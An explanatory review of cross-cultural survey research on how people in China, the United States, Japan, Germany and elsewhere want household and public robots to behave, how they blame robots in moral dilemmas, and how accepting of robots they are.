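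Both of those American averages are below the combined average of 4.71, so the Chinese must have supported telling the truth more than the Americans did. This doesn't fit the researchers' summary, which lists "always tell the truth" among the options that Americans rated higher. Americans wanted more honesty about clothes than the Chinese did, but were less keen on a robot that told an investigator the truth whatever its owner wanted.

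### Where the best option differs

At the bathroom door, Americans preferred that the robot go straight in, by about one point, while Chinese participants slightly preferred that it knock, by 0.23 points. These averages combine the fire and the burst pipe. The type of emergency was associated with 10.3% of the variation in support for going straight in, more than the 3.9% associated with country. People may also have wanted the robot to knock and then go in at once, but because they rated the two options separately, they could express this only by agreeing with both.

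The clearest disagreement was over how the robot should respond when someone asks what it thinks of an outfit. American participants preferred honesty, while Chinese participants preferred tact. If one participant were picked at random from each country, the Chinese participant would favor tact more strongly about 68 times in 100.

However, the Chinese answers depended on whose outfit it was:

| Whose outfit | Be honest (China) | Be tactful (China) |
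|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 4.16 | 5.40 |
| A friend's | 4.20 | 5.63 |
| A stranger's | 5.61 | 4.47 |

Chinese participants wanted robots to be tactful with the owner and the owner's friends, but preferred honesty with strangers by more than a point. The relationship made no significant difference to Americans. Because of this interaction between country and context, "Chinese users want tactful robots" is true only for the owner and people the owner knows. The Chinese average for honesty toward strangers, 5.61, is close to the general American average of 5.40. A manufacturer that set one level of tact for each country would fail to match Chinese preferences for how robots treat strangers.

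Li and colleagues describe the result as a wish for robots that tell white lies to their owners' friends, though a tactful remark needn't be false and the survey had no questions about lying. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people about several robots that deceived someone. One, caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease, told her that her late husband would be home soon. Another secretly filmed a visitor while cleaning a house. Most participants would tolerate the kind lie, according to The Star's *Sweet little lies* (2024), but a majority found the filming unacceptable. So in the home, too, people don't treat honesty as a single rule, and they seem to care about whom the deception serves.

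### Tightness, face and allergies

Li and colleagues offer three main explanations for the differences. One is that China is a tight culture, where norms are stricter. This fits all three scenarios in which an option followed a rule of etiquette, because Chinese participants supported knocking, keeping right and not interrupting dinner more than Americans did. But two of these differences are small, and the third, about the allergy, may have another cause.

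The researchers' second explanation for the gap is that food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the Chinese participants may have weighed safety against manners in the same way but seen less danger to the guest.

The survey could help test this because some versions called the allergy severe. If Chinese respondents tolerated silence because they thought allergies were mild, their tolerance should fall sharply in those versions. If they were mainly following table manners, it should fall less. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

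The third explanation is that China is a face culture, so a robot there should avoid embarrassing anyone. This fits the Chinese preference for tact, but it doesn't obviously explain why tact should matter so much less for strangers, who can lose face too. Low relational mobility may explain the pattern better. A robot that insults a friend does lasting damage where friends are hard to replace, while insulting a stranger does the owner little harm. The researchers didn't consider this idea, and it would need its own test.

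They also suggest that the Chinese see robots as more autonomous, while Americans see them as machines that should obey rules and commands. The groceries scenario supports this, since the Chinese were more willing to let the robot find the information itself. But in the two emergencies, Americans were more willing to have the robot burst into the bathroom or interrupt dinner, which is not what one would expect from people who want a machine to wait for orders.

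None of these explanations has been tested directly, because the survey did not measure how tight participants thought their society was or how much they cared about face. A comparison of just two countries also cannot distinguish between the explanations.

### Could the samples explain it?

The American participants were 40.6 years old on average and the Chinese participants 30.9. Women made up 51% of the American sample and 64% of the Chinese sample. The paper reports no adjustment for age or gender, so some of the apparent cultural differences could be age differences.

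Two other studies suggest that age is not the main cause. The first, *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (Lee and Šabanović, 2014), surveyed people in South Korea, Turkey and the United States. Older participants were more likely to want a robot that understands etiquette and social norms. If the same is true here, we would expect the older American sample to insist on knocking and table manners. Instead, the younger Chinese sample did, so adjusting for age might even widen those gaps.

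The second study has almost the same age imbalance. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed 127 European Americans with an average age of 40.4, 116 Chinese participants with an average age of 31.7, and 105 African Americans. Each participant read about one of six uses of AI, such as managing a home, and described their ideal version. On a scale from 1 to 5, Chinese participants rated a sense of connection with the AI 1.20 points higher than European Americans did. The gap was 1.25 points after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, so age clearly wasn't producing it. However, general wishes about AI are not the same as judgments about norms for a robot at a dinner party.

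It is harder to rule out that the recruitment method affected the results. Li and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and Chinese participants through a survey company, Wjx. Everyone received one dollar for a 15-minute survey, and that payment may attract different sorts of people in the two countries. Because each platform was used in only one country, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the platform from that of the country. The study by Ge and colleagues has the same problem. Recruiting through two or three platforms in each country would show how much the choice of platform matters.

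The two groups may also have used the scale differently. The American averages in the table run from 1.66 to 5.97, while the Chinese averages run only from 3.34 to 5.35. If the Chinese respondents tended to avoid the ends of the scale, their averages would span a narrower range even if both groups had the same priorities. This could account for the hallway results and the weaker Chinese support for asking about groceries, because the Chinese averages there are on the same side of the midpoint as the American ones but closer to it. It can't explain why the Chinese respondents preferred doing nothing to interrupting, or tact to honesty, because giving moderate answers shrinks the distance between two options without reversing their order.

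The reversals are therefore the best evidence of a real difference between the two groups, and the outfit scenario is the strongest case. Chinese participants who read about a friend gave the opposite answer to those who read about a stranger, even though both sets came from the same platform, were of similar ages and used the same scale. Age, platform and answering style can't easily explain why the relationship changed Chinese answers and not American ones.

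### Korea, Turkey and the United States

Lee and Šabanović asked broader questions than what a robot should do in a particular dilemma. Their sample was small and far from representative, with 73 people in Seoul, 46 in Istanbul and 99 Americans, 70 of whom lived in the university town of Bloomington, Indiana. They recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were well educated. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

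| Question | South Korea | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a robot's help in the home | 4.01 | 3.76 | 2.78 |
| A robot needs to use honorifics to older adults | 3.73 | 3.74 | 2.50 |
| A robot should know how and to whom to bow | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.72 |

The question about help in the home measures acceptance. The other two concern norms, and the answers to them differ greatly between countries. This is unsurprising, since Korean has an elaborate system of honorifics and Americans rarely bow. Americans who disagreed probably did not mean that a robot may be rude to old people. Lee and Šabanović classify both statements as Confucian, but the Turkish participants supported honorifics as strongly as the Koreans did, so respect for age in general may be a better description.

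Nationality had no significant effect on how much people wanted a robot to understand etiquette, social norms, hierarchy or the law, though the samples were small enough that real differences could have gone undetected. The answers suggest that people in all three countries want a robot to know the local manners and disagree mainly about what those manners are.

Participants who thought robots should bow or use honorifics were also more willing to have one at home, with correlations of about 0.4. This might mean that people welcome robots they can imagine behaving properly, but it could also reflect differences between countries. The researchers pooled all three countries, and Koreans scored high on both measures while Americans scored low on both, which would create a correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each country.

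All three groups preferred a robot with partial autonomy, and full autonomy was the least popular choice in each, picked by 15% of Koreans, 13% of Americans and 11% of Turks. Ge and colleagues asked what looks like the same question but found a big difference between groups. 76% of Chinese respondents wanted an AI that "has autonomy", compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans.

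The two papers covered different countries, Korea and China, and were published ten years apart, but their answer options also differed. Ge and colleagues made people choose between "little autonomy" and "autonomy", while Lee and Šabanović offered a middle option, which people preferred. Similarly, most people asked about self-driving cars stopped choosing between victims once they could ask for equal treatment. A forced choice can make a modest difference in preference look like a disagreement about whether machines should act on their own. The Chinese participants also rated human control over AI at 3.72 out of 5, lower than the European Americans' 4.21 but still above the middle of the scale.

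A national average can hide large differences within a country. On autonomy, for example, African Americans differed from European Americans about as much as they differed from the Chinese.

### How companies decide what is polite

Someone has to decide how the voice assistants, cameras and thermostats already in homes should act on what they infer about a household. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who work on Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft's platform for connected devices. Most of the interviewees' work was for India and the United Kingdom.

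In the paper, "rights" are what laws, safety standards and company policies require, and "rites" are a household's own norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect. The interviewees described following the rights while trying not to violate the rites. For example, company policy required an announcement that a device was recording, and the team reworded it so it wouldn't interrupt conversation. "We follow GDPR but soften the tone; ethics should still feel polite," one interviewee said, referring to the European Union's data protection law.

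Vishwarupe and colleagues identify four recurring tensions in this work. The first is between automation and the household's sense of being in charge, as in the groceries scenario. Teams dealt with it by limiting what the system could do alone, making its actions reversible and asking for permission. The second is between helpfulness and intrusion, since the same reminder can feel like care in one home and interference in another. Teams adjusted the tone and timing and made it easy to refuse. The third is that a system that learns people's habits can feel like surveillance, so teams asked for consent in stages. The fourth is about disclosure, because too much information overwhelms people and too little seems deceptive. Teams usually compromised on a small permanent signal, with an explanation for anyone who asked.

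The interviews show how designers think about norms, but the researchers spoke to no households, so the interviews can't show whether the designers are right. Designers often learned that they had broken a norm only when users complained, went quiet or stopped using the product. Designers can easily misread these signals, and can learn little from them about people who never bought the device. One interviewee said that an assistant had become "pushy" over several releases, although nothing had broken technically.

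Companies that export face norms that conflict between countries. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025) reports that such teams want to better understand legal and cultural differences between their markets, and it recommends testing products early with users from different regions. Such tests would produce better evidence than a designer's general impression of what Europeans or Southeast Asians consider private.

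### From surveys to robots

Engineers have begun to test whether the AI models that could control household robots can handle such conflicts. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenes, partly from the ten norms of the 2019 survey. Each scene has an image and several actions the robot could take. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. Ten models that can interpret both images and text chose among the actions.

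The models tended to favor safety and accommodating people's routines, and they gave little weight to privacy or to securing sensitive information. In the groceries scenario, by contrast, both Americans and Chinese put the security of their data ahead of efficiency. When the researchers told the models to prioritize a value that conflicted with their usual choice, the models picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Training one of the models on the dataset raised its success in such cases from 18% to 78%.

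These were small models, however, and other AI models generated both the scenes and the residents' reactions. The fictional residents have backgrounds drawn from a survey of 64 countries, but nobody in those countries said what the robot should do.

Larger models are much better at following a household's norms when someone states them. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated robot for six stories, each a week long, including one about a Korean family celebrating Seollal, the Lunar New Year. The robot received the family's rules, such as serving elders before children. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% of the episodes in that story and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 87%. To check that the models weren't just relying on what they already knew about Korea, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that children came first. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had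 passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one.

A robot with a model like these could probably adapt to a family that explained its customs. But many norms are unstated, and the benchmark tests only one family's customs. Its designers also decided in advance what counts as right. For instance, if a resident is planning a surprise and their partner asks about it, the robot must not reveal it, hint at it or lie. If a resident tells a white lie, the robot shouldn't needlessly expose it, but it must still disclose an allergy. The Americans in the 2019 survey would mostly approve of the allergy rule, while many of the Chinese participants might let the robot stay silent.

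Every leading model scored lowest on the story about conflicts between several people, where the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of the episodes. In the 2019 survey, the participant was always the robot's owner, and no participant had to say what the robot should do when two members of a household want different things.

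## Do people in Japan and the United States judge a robot's moral choice differently?

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) asked people in Japan and the United States what a robot should do and how they would judge it afterwards. The household surveys asked only the first question. In the study's scenario, a robot can save four miners by killing a fifth, and it is "reluctant" if it does nothing.

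In an American experiment published in 2015, participants blamed a robot more than a man for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. A Japanese study by Komatsu did not find this pattern, but it used different methods, so the difference in results could have come from either the country or the method.

### What the researchers predicted

Some participants in these studies refuse to judge the robot. They write that it has no conscience or only carries out its program, or they blame the people who built it. The researchers call this disqualifying the robot. Many writers have argued that the Japanese see robots as helpers similar to humans, while Americans see them as alien and fear them. If that is right, Japanese participants should disqualify the robot less often than American participants do.

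Komatsu and colleagues also expected culture to affect what people permit, because norms grow out of a community's religious, social and moral traditions. They based their prediction for Japan on its low relational mobility, which the 42-country trolley study had used to explain why people there are reluctant to sacrifice one person for several. A robot has no friendships to lose, so the researchers expected Japanese participants to permit it to do something they would not permit a human to do. They knew of no reason for Americans to hold robots and humans to different norms.

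The researchers expected blame to follow the same pattern in both countries, with Japanese participants also blaming a robot more than a human for doing nothing. People decide how much to blame an agent by working out what caused the harm, whether the agent intended it and what its reasons were. Earlier research suggests that they do this in similar ways across cultures.

### The mine and the chute

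In the story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a coal mine's rail system when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The repairman or robot can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner who can't hear it because of his headset.

Each participant read about either the man or the robot. They first said whether switching the train was morally permissible. They then learned that the agent had either switched the train or decided not to, and rated the agent's blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible." They also explained both answers in their own words, and the researchers used these explanations to identify those who disqualified the robot.

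One professional translator translated the story into Japanese, and another translated it back into English without seeing the original. The researchers compared the two English versions and corrected the Japanese where they differed.

The first experiment collected new answers only in Japan, from 503 people on a crowdsourcing website, and compared them with existing American data. The second ran in both countries at once, with 786 Japanese students and 499 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It also used a more gruesome story, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops coal and a miner onto the tracks, killing the miner. The researchers expected fewer people to approve of this, making the dilemma harder.

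### Who refused to judge the robot

In the second experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese participants who read about the robot disqualified it, compared with 25.1% of the Americans (p = .04). The difference came entirely from participants' explanations of their blame ratings, in which 16.7% of the Japanese and 23.8% of the Americans disqualified the robot. In each country, 4.6% of participants did so when explaining what the robot was permitted to do. Nearly everyone in both countries would apply a norm to a robot, but Americans were somewhat less willing to blame it.

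The first experiment found a difference in the same direction, with 16.3% in Japan against an average of 32.0% in three earlier American studies, which Malle and Scheutz describe in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* However, that American average is about seven points higher than the American figure in the second experiment, so American samples differed from each other about as much as they differed from Japanese ones.

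The Japanese students rated robots higher than the Americans did for feelings, for mental abilities such as memory and self-control, and for trustworthiness. But none of these ratings predicted the differences between the countries in disqualification or norms. This result does not support the usual explanation for such a gap, which is that the Japanese attribute more of a mind to robots.

### What the robot was permitted to do

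The researchers left out the people who had disqualified the robot and compared the answers of the rest. The table shows the share who thought the sacrifice permissible.

| Sample | For the robot | For the human | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, switch | 64.7% | 54.8% | +9.9 |
| United States, switch (2015 data) | 73.5% | 65.4% | +8.1 |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% | +10.9 |
| United States, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% | −2.0 |

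In the chute story, the Japanese students were 10.9 points more permissive toward the robot than toward the human, while the Americans were 2.0 points less permissive toward the robot. These differences are 12.9 points apart, and this interaction between country and type of agent is the evidence for the researchers' prediction (p = .04). Given the sample sizes, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 25 points, so the true difference could be large or close to zero.

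The Japanese and the Americans held the robot to nearly the same norm, with a gap of 4.2 points, but differed by 17.1 points over whether a man may kill one miner to save four. This fits the idea that relational mobility makes Japanese people wary of humans who sacrifice others. However, the researchers did not measure relational mobility, so they could not test this explanation.

The first experiment did not show the predicted interaction. Participants in both countries were somewhat more permissive toward the robot, and the difference did not vary significantly between countries (p = .92). Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the switch story was too easy a dilemma to reveal cultural differences, since most people in both countries approved of switching the train. The table doesn't support this very well, because the Japanese difference was about ten points in both stories while the American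 difference changed.

A simpler explanation is that the older American figure was unreliable. It came from only 127 people, and its 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = .36). When two of the researchers repeated the American study, they found no difference in norms between humans and robots. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave a version of the switch story to 1,002 American adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. They found that 71.1% thought the sacrifice permissible for the repairman, and the percentage was the same for the robot. Chen and Xie note that Malle and others also found similar norms for humans and robots across thirteen studies.

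These results make the American part of the finding fairly secure, and the Japanese part is based on two samples that agree closely. Together, this evidence makes the difference between the countries more believable than a single p-value of .04 would, though none of these later studies repeated the comparison.

### Students and online workers

In the second experiment, the Japanese participants averaged 21 years old and 69% were men, while the Americans averaged 36.7 and 48% were men. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to read about a human or a robot, age and sex can't explain the difference within each country between judgments of the human and the robot. They could still explain why that difference varied between the countries, for example if young men are especially permissive toward robots.

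Komatsu and colleagues reply that their two Japanese samples also differed greatly from each other, yet gave similar results. The crowdsourced participants in the first experiment averaged 45.7 years old, more than twice the age of the students. This answers the worry about age well, since the Japanese difference barely changed. It is a weaker answer for other features the Japanese samples may have had in common, such as the proportion of men, which was high in both.

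Leaving out the people who disqualified the robot also meant that the two groups being compared were no longer fully random. The researchers removed 74 Japanese and 77 American participants, all of whom had read about the robot, and had no equivalent group to remove from those who read about the human. The American robot group lost a larger share of its members than the Japanese one. The effect on the 12.9 points depends on how the excluded people answered the permissibility question, which the paper doesn't report.

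Chen and Xie's experiment suggests a rival explanation for the difference in norms. When they told some participants that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share who thought the sacrifice permissible fell from 71.1% to 61.8%. When participants judged the engineers for programming it that way, the figure was 62.9%. Mentioning the engineers lowered Americans' approval by about as much as replacing the human with a robot raised it in Japan.

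Chen and Xie think people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to letting a machine make such decisions at all. If Americans are quicker than Japanese people to think of the engineers when they read about a robot, they might judge the robot more strictly even if people in both countries have the same norms for machines. Repeating Chen and Xie's experiment in Japan would test this.

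The wording of the question also matters. Among Chen and Xie's participants, 89 thought the sacrifice impermissible but said the agent should make it anyway. "Permissible" can also mean what a person privately accepts or what others would accept. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), a study of English and Chinese samples, asked people to estimate how many out of 100 others would find a sacrifice acceptable. The gap between what people would do and what they judged acceptable was the reverse of that found in earlier studies that asked for personal views. Komatsu and colleagues' question doesn't specify which meaning applies, and participants in the two countries may have read it differently.

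### Blame for doing nothing

When the agent opened the chute, participants in the two countries combined blamed the robot and the human almost equally, at 42.4 and 41.2 on the slider. When it did nothing, they gave the robot 23.7 and the human 14.3. This pattern did not differ significantly between the countries, although Americans assigned more blame overall (an average of 36.5, compared with 26.6 in Japan). Japanese participants in the first experiment also showed the pattern, giving the robot 30.4 and the human 22.0 for inaction, but the test of the whole pattern fell just short of significance (p = .06).

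In the second experiment, the evidence was weaker in the United States, even though researchers had first found the pattern there. The extra blame for an inactive robot was 0.42 standard deviations in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, and the American result was not significant by itself. The researchers point out that their American sample was about 40% smaller, and that two earlier sets of American data for the chute story had shown effects of 0.43 and 0.42.

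The researchers also separately analyzed the people who had called the sacrifice permissible and then learned that the agent had done nothing. These participants presumably saw inaction as a failure, and in both countries they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. This is the best evidence that the two countries share the pattern, but it comes from only about 250 people, and the researchers ran this analysis after the full American sample had given a weak result.

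Komatsu and colleagues think the difference may come from leniency toward humans. People can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill someone, so they forgive the man, but they can't imagine the robot's decision in the same way. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* gives this idea some support. Participants judged the actions of human drivers in road accidents more favorably than those of autonomous cars, and the gap shrank when the researchers gave the car humanlike features.

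### An AI pilot in three countries

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) added Germany to the comparison. The 307 participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, either a human or an autonomous AI, instead bombs surrendering soldiers.

In all three countries, people found the act about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, but held the AI less morally responsible. This reverses the result in the mine. The leniency explanation can explain both results, because people can excuse a repairman who cannot bring himself to kill, but not a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers.

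The AI's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from the middle in Japan. The Japanese result does not support the idea that people there are especially ready to treat robots as moral agents, but only 87 Japanese people took part and only some of them judged the AI. Participants in every country held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human.

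The gap between the human and the AI pilot was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. On these figures, Americans were closer to the Japanese than to the Germans, which doesn't fit a simple East-West divide. Kneer and Christen stress how similar the countries were, because none of the interactions between country and type of pilot was significant. But with around 100 people per country, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the interaction for this gap was fairly close to significance (p = .088).

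### Car crashes and blog posts

Chinese and American participants tend to judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers for the same crash. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed data from 325 Chinese participants who read about a fatal crash in a car that a human and a computer drove together. Participants rated the blame for the computer and its manufacturer at 7.92 out of 10 when the computer caused the crash, and the blame for the human driver at 7.42 when the human caused it. Because the question combined the computer with its manufacturer, some of the extra blame may have been for the company. Chu and colleagues also describe an American study in which people judged driverless cars more responsible than human drivers even for accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree.

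However, studies differ on whether people blame a machine more or less than a human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Such differences can appear within a single country, so a researcher who ran one scenario in Japan and a different one in Germany could mistake the effect of the scenario for an effect of culture.

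Findings on what people permit machines to do are just as mixed. In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023), by a team in China, people held robots and humans to similar norms when the choice was to divert a trolley. When it was to push someone off a footbridge, more thought a robot should do it than thought a human should. This resembles the Japanese leniency toward the robot at the chute. But *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) found that Chinese participants preferred to leave life-or-death decisions on the road to human drivers. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports that participants in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* found an AI's actions in the trolley dilemma less permissible than a human's. So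 the Japanese result doesn't establish that East Asians in general permit machines to do more.

The option of doing nothing may be crucial to the results from the mine. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments by a Finnish group, using a rescue in which the agent had to save someone. People judged a robot more positively for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. The same result appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. An expectation that robots should simply save the greater number can't explain this result.

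*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with one trained on Robin's own writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation.

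On a 100-point scale, British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for spreading disinformation with a personalized or standard AI model than without AI. American and Chinese participants made no significant distinction. For a useful post, participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalized model than the standard one. In China, the difference was only 5 points and not significant. Neither result divided the Western countries from the Asian ones. Some of the differences between countries may reflect who remained in the samples, because 23% of British participants failed a comprehension check, compared with 6% of Chinese participants.

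People may also blame machines more readily in a survey than in person. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found that participants in a laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish a robot, and that participants online were more likely to punish it. Komatsu and colleagues collected all their answers online and acknowledge that researchers need to study these judgments with other methods.

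## Are East Asians more accepting of robots than Europeans and Americans?

Many people believe that East Asians, especially the Japanese, welcome robots while Westerners fear them. In *Culture shock in the robot age*, Cross quotes the writer Thomas Ramge, who says that Europeans see robots as enemies, Americans as servants, the Chinese as colleagues and the Japanese as friends. Popular culture seems to fit this view, since Japan's most famous fictional robot is Astro Boy, a hero with feelings, while Hollywood's is the Terminator. The usual explanation is that Japan's Shinto religion includes animism, the belief that objects as well as living things can have a spirit.

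The belief that East Asians are more accepting of robots combines three questions: whether people accept robots near them, whether they treat robots fairly, and what kind of relationship they want with them. The answers can differ, so someone may be happy for a robot to clean the train station but still cut in front of it. People who are nervous around robots may also feel guilty about cheating one.

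Cross and two colleagues reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots. She reports that participants from Asia, mostly from Japan and South Korea, were often more open than Westerners to robots in social roles such as childcare or housework, and more realistic about what robots can do. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 50 studies as finding that people in Japan and Korea encounter robots more but see them less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France. That description gives less support to the common belief that East Asians are more accepting of robots. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can want help with the housework and have a low opinion of the robots available. Most of the participants in Cross's review came from Japan or the United States, so "East Asian" in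 this research often means Japanese.

### A cleaning robot in the street

Most people will encounter their first public robot without choosing to. For *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), Zeng, Fechner and colleagues surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about such an encounter. Participants saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a meter high, read a description of encountering it, and then answered the question "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The two samples were closely matched in age and sex, unlike many in this field.

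The Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44, both well above the middle of the scale. The Germans were slightly more accepting, contrary to the common belief. A randomly chosen German participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 56% of the time, with ties split evenly. The p-value was .045, but the researchers compared the countries on 21 measures, and that many tests produce about one result below .05 on average by chance alone. The survey is therefore good evidence that the Japanese are not much more accepting of these robots than the Germans, but only weak evidence that the Germans are more accepting.

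The countries differed more in how the robot made people feel. The Japanese rated it higher than the Germans did as an emotional threat (3.19 against 2.38), as a physical threat (3.27 against 2.52) and as a cause of fear (2.77 against 2.21). These averages are all below the middle of the scale, so the typical Japanese participant was not frightened. The Japanese also expected to enjoy encounters with it slightly more than the Germans did. The two groups found the robot about equally warm and useful.

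To find out what makes people accept the robot, the researchers used a causal discovery program, which estimates from the answers alone which factors influence which. The program predicts each of the other factors from one factor, such as trust, and checks whether the prediction errors are statistically independent of that factor. If they are, the factor probably comes earlier in the chain of causes. The program puts the factor that best passes this check first, removes its influence, and repeats this with the rest. It used the same order for both countries but let the strength of each link differ.

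In both countries, people who thought social norms favored such robots were more accepting of them. The other direct influences differed. In Germany, finding the robot useful and interesting raised acceptance, and anger lowered it. In Japan, trust and surprise raised it, and fear lowered it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends more on function in Germany and more on trust and emotion in Japan.

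The two countries differ less than this contrast suggests. Once the researchers included indirect effects, trust and social norms were the strongest positive influences in both. The researchers ran the program on 5,000 resampled versions of the data and reported only links that appeared in more than half of the runs. A link that appeared in 55% of the German runs and 45% of the Japanese ones would be reported only for Germany, even though the countries barely differed.

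A single survey also can't establish causes without strong assumptions. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several of the measured ones, but cheerfulness, for example, might make a person more trusting, more interested and more accepting. The researchers also specified in advance that acceptance comes last in the causal order, so the analysis could not have shown that accepting robots leads people to trust them, which is quite plausible. The survey used one picture of one robot and included only one question about acceptance.

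Other comparisons of the two countries have had conflicting results. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) cites one in which the Japanese were less accepting and trusting of robots than Germans. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) describes a survey in which the Japanese were more comfortable than Germans or Americans with robots as part of daily life, while Americans were the most interested in buying one.

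### What people say and how fast they react

People may tell researchers what they think they ought to feel about robots, so Diana and colleagues gave Dutch and Japanese participants both a questionnaire and an Implicit Association Test. Participants first answered 14 items about their attitudes to robots, including whether they would feel nervous operating one in front of others. The Implicit Association Test then measured how readily they connected robots with good or bad things.

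In this test, people sort pictures and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In some rounds, robots share a key with bad words and humans with good ones, and in others the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster when robots share a key with bad words has an implicit preference for humans. Scores run from −2, a total preference for robots, to 2, a total preference for humans.

In the first experiment, the Japanese reported less negative attitudes than the Dutch (38.04 against 43.61), though the difference was only borderline significant after adjusting for age and education (p = .051). In the second experiment, the total scores were almost identical, at 36.30 and 36.14. The Japanese were less negative about robots and emotions in the first experiment, and about situations in which they would have to interact with a robot in the second. Diana and colleagues say it remains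 unclear what exactly the two cultures disagree about. Earlier studies had found that the Japanese were more negative than the Dutch.

The implicit test showed a slight preference for humans over robots, with an average of 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the countries, and the Japanese preference for humans was weaker than the Dutch one in the first experiment but stronger in the second. Dutch participants who reported more negative attitudes toward robots on the questionnaire also had a stronger implicit preference for humans, but the two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants.

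The experiments had a serious problem with missing data. Only 320 of the 669 people recruited finished both tests, and the researchers lost more than half of the Japanese participants. If people who disliked robots were more likely to drop out in one country than in the other, the comparison could be misleading.

In a smaller study, *Walking in the uncanny valley* (2015), Destephe, Brandao and colleagues showed videos of a walking humanoid robot to 47 French and 22 Japanese participants. The French participants felt warmer toward robots and safer with them than the Japanese did. Both groups preferred people to robots on average, but felt safer with robots. The Japanese sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the study is weak evidence about Japan, but it doesn't support the common belief that East Asians are more accepting of robots.

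### Robots that resemble people

The belief about Japan may be truer of robots that look like people than of cleaning robots, which look like machines. Westerners are often uneasy about robots that look almost human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Castelo and Sarvary ran three online experiments to test whether the Japanese react the same way.

In the first two experiments, participants saw pictures of robots that would help around the house. Jibo looks nothing like a person, Kuri slightly resembles one, and Nadine has humanlike skin and hair. The second experiment added a photograph of the woman Nadine was made to look like. Some participants read that she was a person, and others that she was a robot. In the third experiment, participants saw Pepper, a customer-service robot, and read either that it could understand and express emotions or that it couldn't. The table shows how comfortable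 people felt on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | What participants saw | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | Woman described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Woman described as a person | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper without emotions | 6.78 | 5.02 |
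| 3 | Pepper with emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

Japanese participants were more comfortable than Americans only with robots that looked very human, and this difference was significant only in the second experiment. Even in that experiment, they were more comfortable with Kuri than with the humanlike Nadine. In the first experiment, they were significantly less comfortable than Americans with Jibo and Kuri. The label on the photograph lowered comfort by 3.74 points among Americans and 1.74 points among the Japanese.

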